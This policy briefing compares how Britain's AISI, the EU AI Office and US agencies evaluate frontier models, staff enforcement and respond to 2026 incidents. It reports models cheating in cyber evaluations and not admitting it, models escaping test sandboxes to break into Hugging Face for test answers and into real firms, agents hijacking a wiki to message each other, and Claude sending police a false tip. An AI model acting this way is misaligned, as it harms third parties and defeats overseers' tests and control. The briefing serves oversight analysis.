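In the technical paper, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answer was right and five times without. The model could keep submitting answers, and when its working memory filled up, it replaced earlier steps with a summary.

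They added data that AISI had already collected on cyberattacks. Ten models tried 71 tasks in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters, with each attempt capped at 50 million tokens. Five models tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million.

On the 71 tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens; it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

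AISI also converted the scores into time horizons. In this briefing, a model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Under AISI's earlier cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had a horizon of roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, it was about 14 hours. The larger budget also made the measured trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

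The low cap distorts the results because longer tasks need more tokens, so it cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected. It lowers newer models' scores the most because they make better use of long runs. AISI warns that scores from restricted budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate agents and can hide the scale of the risk. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, describes how a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold at which a developer or government would act.

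The warning does not apply to every kind of test. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budgets evaluators typically use with their own larger budgets, averaging over the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
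| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Extra tokens raised scores on the two software tests only a little, partly because evaluators already run them with large token budgets. They barely helped in medicine, even though the usual budget there is tiny. AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Agents can do this in cyberattacks, so an office that worries about them has more reason than most to pay for long runs.

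The cyber results also have limits. AISI did not collect the data under the controlled conditions of the main experiment, and the software notified models when they had succeeded. This feedback is fairly realistic, though, because a real intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

This is a serious problem for anyone who counts evaluations. Suppose an office has a fixed number of tokens and gives each model five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 attempts in total. If every attempt used its full allowance, the tokens needed to test one model at 50 million per attempt would test twenty models at 2.5 million. With the lower allowance, the office would produce twenty times as many evaluations, but it would tell ministers that the best models can handle two hours of an expert's work, when the true figure is at least 14. Running more evaluations could therefore leave the government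 knowing less about the danger it most needs to understand.

Yet AISI could probably have afforded a higher cap. In the study with Irregular, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, 355 attempts would cost about $3,550 per model, a trivial sum for an institute with £60 million a year. Evaluators had kept token budgets low because earlier models quickly got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. In cyber tests, this was no longer true of the models of late 2025.

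Cost will matter more as models take on longer tasks. Success in these tests rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to need billions of tokens. At $60 for 50 million tokens, one attempt using a billion would cost $1,200, and 355 attempts would cost $426,000. Doing this for 30 models would cost about $12.8 million, or 16% of AISI's annual budget. This is a rough extrapolation, since prices vary between models and tend to fall, but it suggests that a budget meant only to maintain current operations would eventually limit what AISI could find out.

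AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets. It is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If it succeeds, it could spend less on compute without learning less.

### Runs in which the model cheated

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Later in July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, without being prompted to, by breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum estimates because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

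A result can still be valid if the model tried to cheat. AISI's staff read the records of the runs behind every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no model successfully cheated in those results. This checking is slow, and the models did not reliably report cheating when asked. Their written reasoning often gave no sign of it either. AISI acknowledges that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely, and says it seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

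Ordinary faults can also make a capable model look weak. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs, which found refusals and broken tools. Reviewing records takes staff time, so an office that doubled its tests without hiring anyone would have half as much time to check each one. A useful count would include only evaluations that someone had reviewed, and would list the token budget for each.

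### What the findings changed

The best evidence that AISI's work has an effect comes from the security flaws it finds. Its testers regularly find ways to make a model give dangerous help despite its safeguards, and they report these to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Company documents support this account by crediting AISI with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. These credits carry some weight because the companies had no obligation to include them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

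Safeguards have also improved. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about fortyfold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI probably deserves some of the credit, but the companies have their own safety teams and reasons to avoid scandal, and nobody has measured how safeguards would have developed without AISI. None of these accounts mentions a specific model that a company delayed or withheld because of what AISI found.

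There is less evidence of what ministers do with AISI's findings. The findings can easily reach the top of government, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI's main public report, on trends in frontier AI, deliberately makes no policy recommendations. DSIT describes publishing the report as a key achievement of the year, treating the output itself as evidence of success. The only indicator the department lists for its goal of trustworthy technology is the share of adults who say they have seen potentially harmful content online, which would change little if AISI doubled its work or closed.

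In October 2026 the government tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). AISI's results may have helped persuade ministers, but a year of alarming news about AI may have helped too.

The clause would fill a gap that AISI's output figures don't show. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that this arrangement has come under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten weaknesses in British AI policy. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

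AISI's evaluations measure the government's ability to find out what a model can do, which comes before making or enforcing any rule. The fixes that companies make show that the government can also persuade them. Neither shows whether Britain could make an unwilling developer change or withdraw a model, as the US government, which has a much smaller testing centre, did in June. If a developer refused access, AISI's count would be one lower than otherwise, and an outsider could not tell whether the developer had refused or AISI had never asked.

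## The EU AI Office: headcount and the first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to compel providers of general-purpose AI models to cooperate, a legal power that AISI lacks. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the office as the only authority that may enforce the EU AI Act's rules on those models. The office has both testing staff and the power to stop a model, which were split between agencies in the United States, so its resources should be easier to compare with its results. But the size of its staff depends on who is counted, and its formal enforcement has consisted only of letters so far.

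### One office, several headcounts

In spring 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

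The figure of 140 covers much more than enforcement. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes the office's five units at its creation in 2024. The regulation and compliance unit coordinates how the Act applies across the EU and handles investigations and sanctions. The AI safety unit works on systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The other three units deal with research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. In 2024 the Commission already planned for "more than 140" staff, so Virkkunen's answer shows the office reaching its original target, not growing in response to stronger models.

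At the end of July 2026, the compliance and safety units together had 71 employees, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half of the office's staff. In the same week, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. This is presumably the safety unit, which would leave 35 people in regulation and compliance. The difference between 36 and Virkkunen's "over 40" could come from departures or a different way of counting staff.

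The Commission then announced an expansion. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story from 31 July, reported that an additional 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, so a current headcount of 178 for the AI Office (140 plus 38) probably includes staff who have not arrived.

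| Date | Number | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | the whole office, with some 30 working on the AI Act |
| Spring 2026 | more than 140 | the whole office |
| Spring 2026 | over 40 | the AI safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | the unit that evaluates advanced models |
| July 2026 | 71 | the safety unit and the compliance unit together |
| July 2026 | 38, or about 40 | new posts, expected during 2027 |

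The 2024 figures come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, in European Business Review. If the 30 people he cites did the same work as the later 71, enforcement staff more than doubled while the office as a whole grew by about two-thirds. Growth in total headcount would then understate how far the Commission had shifted its effort towards enforcement.

The number of staff per supervised product could fall even as the AI Office's headcount rises. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 extra people, partly to centralise enforcement in Brussels. Amendments to the Act have since made the AI Office responsible for AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The Council of the EU describes this as oversight of "a large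 number of AI systems".

Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* points to a shortage of experts, the EU citizenship requirement and the need to balance nationalities. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. The office gets some help from people outside its headcount, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate, named in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

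### Pour Demain's estimate of 160

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither source gives the calculation, and it matters whether the figure came from adding up tasks, as the Institute for Progress did for the American centre, or from the size of a comparable regulator. The American costing implied a similar number, 165 to 185 people for a fully equipped centre. But that centre would not have to investigate or fine anyone, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

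The size of the shortfall depends on which staff are counted. AI Founders compares 160 with 36, so the team would have to more than quadruple. If all 71 people in both units are counted, staffing would have to grow by a factor of 2.3, and it would still be about 49 short after adding the posts expected in 2027. A fair count lies somewhere in between, because the compliance unit handles investigations but also works on rules unrelated to frontier models.

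The figure of 160 could be confusing because Transformer used the same number in 2025 for the AI Office's total staff. The Commission could one day truthfully announce that the AI Office had 160 people while fewer than half of them supervised general-purpose models.

AI Founders also predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints, because 36 officials cover the whole EU. That may be right for the small Czech firms it advises, but it was already doubtful for model providers when the article appeared on 8 September, because the AI Office had just written to more than 30 companies at once.

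### Letters, but no orders or fines

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers and obtain access to their models for evaluation. It can require a company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor.

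The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found it less simple than the title suggests. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions.

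Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* separates two sets of requests. One asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

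The other went to more than 30 companies and covered how they comply with European copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The figure of "more than 30", which some reports apply to the whole exercise, therefore mostly reflects copyright work and is a poor measure of how closely the AI Office examines dangerous capabilities.

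Virkkunen did not name the recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), she said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security and monitoring, after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures about that summer's agent intrusions insufficient.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation under its new powers, no corrective order and no fine against a model provider. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier model, so these tests probably also relied on the companies' consent.

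### Five explanations for the missing orders and fines

Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request normally gets a second one before it risks a fine. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so some of the Act's duties do not yet apply to them. If lack of time explains why the files are still at the letter stage, second requests, evaluations or orders should follow during 2027. If every file is still at that stage at the end of 2027, this explanation will look weak.

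Companies may also be obeying the rules. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's requirements. Compliance on copyright is incomplete, though, because Euractiv found that many developers had published few details about their training data, or none. Outsiders can measure this by listing the models on the European market and checking which have an adequate public summary of their training data. Much of the safety documentation is confidential, so the AI Office would have to measure compliance on safety by examining a random sample of providers and publishing the share that met their obligations, much as the imaginary regulator needed random inspections to interpret its 16 cases.

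The evidence for informal settlement is better. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August and, if anything, intensify. It uses formal powers when these dialogues fail. Mätzler, who saw the earlier supervision from the companies' side, describes it as very cooperative. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

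This makes the number of formal requests a poor measure of effort, because the companies that officials work with most closely may receive the fewest. To show that dialogue works, the Commission could publish how many companies it has talked to and what each changed. The Act also lets a provider settle visibly by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as Christoph explains. A series of such commitments would be good evidence of informal influence, but the Commission has announced none.

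Political restraint is harder to detect. A New York Times article from September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, because doing so alone could harm the EU economically and geopolitically. Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Any restraint would have to be specific to AI, because the Commission is not generally afraid of American technology companies. ABC News reports that the EU fined Big Tech billions of euros in the week before the AI Office gained its powers. Internal documents could settle the matter if they showed that officials had a case ready and their superiors stopped it. Holland calls this kind of deliberate choice forbearance.

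The last possibility is that legal or practical limits prevent the AI Office from doing more. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's intrusions. Hiring more engineers would not remove these legal limits. The practical limits are the small safety unit and the scarcity of independent experts who can assess a frontier model. Christoph considers the scarcity of experts even more severe. If staff shortages were the main obstacle, companies' answers would sit unread for months and enforcement would speed up as new recruits arrived. But faster enforcement in 2027 would also fit the view that the AI Office just needed time, so the number of days between receiving a company's answer and taking the next step would be more informative.

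On present evidence, lack of time and a preference for dialogue explain most of the record. Restraint or a shortage of staff may also have contributed, and a small office has reason to prefer dialogue because it takes fewer resources than litigation.

### The Digital Services Act took 27 months to produce a fine

The Commission has a longer record of enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The duties of the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December of that year, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. In June 2024 Euronews reported that a Commission envoy expected the investigations to finish within months. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025.

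| | Digital Services Act | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement staff | 200 planned by the end of 2025 | 71 in two units in July 2026 |
| Enforcement began | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | after about 4 months | none announced after 4 months |
| First fine | after about 27 months | none after 4 months |

Even if the AI Office moved as fast as the better-staffed DSA team did, it would not issue its first fine until November 2028, so a count of fines would stay at zero for another two years. The planned figure of 200 is what Virkkunen promised, according to European Business Review, so it does not show how many people worked on the DSA in 2023. However, Christoph says the DSA team had access to a larger staff than the AI Office has, and to years of experience in competition law.

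Counting "enforcement actions" more broadly would reverse the comparison. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 DSA actions between May and the autumn of 2025. That total seems to include requests for information as well as formal proceedings, such as the four opened against pornography sites that May. Under the same definition, the AI Office took more than 30 actions in its first month, with a fraction of the staff. Such counts give equal weight to a request for information that can take a day to draft and proceedings that may occupy a team for years.

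The EU also does some of its work on AI under the DSA. In January 2026 the Commission used it to investigate X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Someone who looked only at the AI Office would miss that case and the staff who worked on it.

Headcount did not predict the pace of enforcement in any simple way. The larger team opened proceedings within four months and the smaller one apparently has not, as one would expect from their headcounts. But the smaller team sent its first requests within three weeks, and the larger one took more than two years to impose a fine. Two laws are too few to establish a pattern, particularly because the AI Act gives officials more reason to negotiate first.

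The case against X suggests that headcount was not the only thing delaying the first fine. In July 2024, the Commission published preliminary findings on the three issues for which it eventually fined the company: misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision came 17 months later. X had a right to defend itself, which takes time, but investigators had already done much of the work when the Commission published those findings.

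## How three governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 tested the American, British and European bodies in roughly the same way. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Between July and October, several AI companies disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. The dates on which each government obtained access, published results or opened an inquiry show how fast it responded. Resources can explain only part of why some governments responded faster than others.

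### Access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations, which used it mainly to look for weaknesses in their own networks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Governments could use it only if Anthropic agreed.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos also solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, while no model had solved any tasks at that level before April 2025. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that its simulated networks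 had no active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had then published two assessments within 36 days of the announcement. It followed them with advice to organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and pointed them to an existing government scheme. The advice was not binding, and AISI's post does not indicate how many organisations followed it.

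The US testing centre was at work just as early. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 14 April that the centre was already testing Mythos's hacking abilities, despite the president's ban on working with Anthropic. The centre has no known public report on Mythos, so outsiders can compare the two institutes' start dates but not their findings.

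Within days, the White House also set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, according to the Institute for Progress. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, had to wait much longer. On 21 April Axios reported that CISA had no access to Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on it and the National Security Agency was already using the model. CISA got full access around early June, about two months after the announcement, and even then the White House had not set clear rules for using the model (Defense One, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar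 say*, 2026).

The testing centre was testing Mythos roughly eight weeks before CISA could open it, and budget cuts may not explain the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios found it unclear whether the agency's troubles were the cause. CISA also still has a far larger budget than the testing centre. The cut that President Trump proposed for CISA, up to $707 million, is about 70 times the centre's annual appropriation.

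The US government took its strongest action in June, when it forced the withdrawal of two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US had used its legal power to get better access, which Britain and the EU could only request at the time.

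The EU spent five months asking for model access. In May the European Commission said that OpenAI had offered access to its latest model but that talks with Anthropic had not got that far (KFGO). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office gained its powers in August, the EU would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed".

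Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join its testing programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the two sides still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*), and the American export ban came before they had finished. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

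ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. That was 156 days after the first Mythos announcement and nine days after Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing, and it was unclear what would happen if the tests found a serious problem (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

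### Who noticed the intrusions

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's co-founder at first suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated. This suggests that Hugging Face noticed the attack before it knew the source, but it is not certain who noticed it first.

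The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which uncovered three incidents. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

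In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

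| What happened | When it began | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki | spring | outside researchers | early September |
| OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses | May | not clear | September |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | summer | not clear | 21 July |
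| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | October |

No public authority is known to have discovered any of the incidents. Of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's incidents, the two that the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not yet reached the third, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reported.

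The length of a reporting delay depends on whether it is measured from the incident or from its detection. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. That was six days after detection but at least three months after the earliest incident, because nobody had been looking. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not limit how long the incident can go undetected.

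In the Philadelphia case, detecting and reporting the false tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. But the police had received it in July and had no way to recognise it as an AI incident, so they too depended on Anthropic to tell them.

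The wiki case lasted longer. OpenAI's agents used the site for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The early probing of Hugging Face became public even later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, dates it to May, nearly two months before the main break-in. Catching it then might have left time to prevent that break-in.

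### Letters and inquiries

Of the three, only the EU has a law that clearly requires AI companies to report some incidents of this kind. Providers of the most advanced models must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which The Next Web reports as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

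The results so far are mixed. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the EU about their incidents before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares). OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki incident, but the Commission would not disclose when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its deadline.

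About five weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have received one. The requests cover, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

News reports differ on whether the EU's requests to companies count as an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The AI Office's total for "incidents investigated" is therefore at least two under the first description and zero under the second, even though the work done is the same.

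In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI with a letter on 9 September, 50 days after the company's disclosure (Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The inquiry is an action by a public authority, but it is better evidence of one senator's interest than of the executive branch's ability to investigate. Federal agencies may be conducting unannounced inquiries, particularly where the intrusions could have broken criminal law.

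American lawmakers also proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That power is of limited use if the department does not know about a problem. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events.

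ITPro reports that AISI published a post on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. The research is useful and may explain more about the incidents than a letter to the company would. But AISI cannot require a developer to hand over records, so a count of formal investigations would leave out its work.

None of these inquiries is known to have finished. The companies had already made changes on their own initiative. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and in October it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These were probably the most important safety measures anyone took in response, but no regulator's output figures would include them.

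### What "incidents investigated" leaves out

For an authority that investigates incidents, the denominator is the number that occurred. The share it investigates is the product of two fractions:

investigated ÷ occurred = (investigated ÷ disclosed) × (disclosed ÷ occurred)

In a hypothetical example, 40 incidents occur, companies disclose 10, and the authority investigates 5, which is half of the disclosed incidents but only one-eighth of the total. The companies then search their records more carefully and disclose 30. If the authority still has time to investigate only 5, its share of disclosed incidents drops to one-sixth. The authority looks worse on this measure because the companies disclosed more, even though it investigated as many incidents as before.

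An authority could easily publish the first fraction, but nobody knows the second because companies hold most of the records. The 2026 incident totals grew whenever someone searched. Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Its October report covered other evaluations and internal use, and found more. Part of the increase came from the wider search, so the totals alone don't show whether Claude became more dangerous over those months.

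Anthropic's July review shows how incidents could be reported as a rate. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every developer had to do the same review and report both numbers, an authority could compare companies and track the rate over time. It would still need to check a sample of the records itself, because a company that searched badly could miss break-ins and report too low a rate.

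The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, because four of the runs hit the same organisation. In another of the incidents, harmful code that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems, which an authority could record as one incident or as 15.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The OECD's monitor sorts news reports about AI into "incidents", where harm has occurred, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. It labelled the Hugging Face break-in an incident. But the OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) labels an article about European officials' reaction to models escaping from tests as a hazard, because the article described warnings and not actual harm. Both labels follow the monitor's rules, but the count partly reflects how journalists reported the same summer's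 events.

The German wiki is a harder case because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither deadline in the Code of Practice obviously applies. OpenAI complained that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions (Euronews (2026)). The dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing before release also matters, because OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal model that it never released. The Commission holds that companies must manage the risks of their most advanced models from the start of large-scale training until retirement. If a court disagreed, some of the most serious intrusions would be excluded from the European denominator.

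Investigators who rely on disclosure can also focus on the wrong companies. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents, both received formal requests, and OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry. A developer that never reviewed its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have attracted less attention. Investigators can reduce this bias by asking every major developer the same questions, and the AI Office has partly done this by writing to several providers of advanced models.

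### Did the better-funded bodies respond faster?

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body and its resources | testing centre, about $10 million a year | AISI, about £60 million a year | AI Office, about 70 staff in the two main enforcement units |
| First access to a Mythos model | by 14 April (testing centre); around early June (CISA) | April | by 10 September (ENISA) |
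| Assessments of Mythos published | none known | two by 13 May | none known |
| Main action after Mythos | forced withdrawal of two later models for 19 days | security advice | negotiations over access |
| Known response to the intrusions | Senate inquiry from 9 September | research post by AISI | formal requests from 24 August |

Larger budgets did not consistently go with stronger responses. AISI, which has about eight times the budget of the American testing centre, was the only one of the bodies to publish assessments of Mythos. That fits the view that money helps, but the American centre seems to have started testing at about the same time, and officials' decisions affect what it may publish. AISI could also compare Mythos with earlier models straight away because it had been running cyber tests on models since 2023. One year's budget would not reflect those earlier years of work.

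The three governments rank differently depending on which response is measured. The United States took the strongest action over Mythos, through a department that already had export-control powers. The EU was the last to get access, but the first of the three known to have used legal powers to demand information after the intrusions. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so staffing explains little of why the EU was slow in spring and relatively fast in August.

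Comparing the same agency's dealings with two companies is more informative, because its resources stay the same. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. It waited 156 days from the first announcement for access to a Mythos model, more than 20 times as long. The main differences were that OpenAI had been offering access since May, while Anthropic negotiated for months and the American export ban obstructed access. The new European powers may have helped in both cases by September, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

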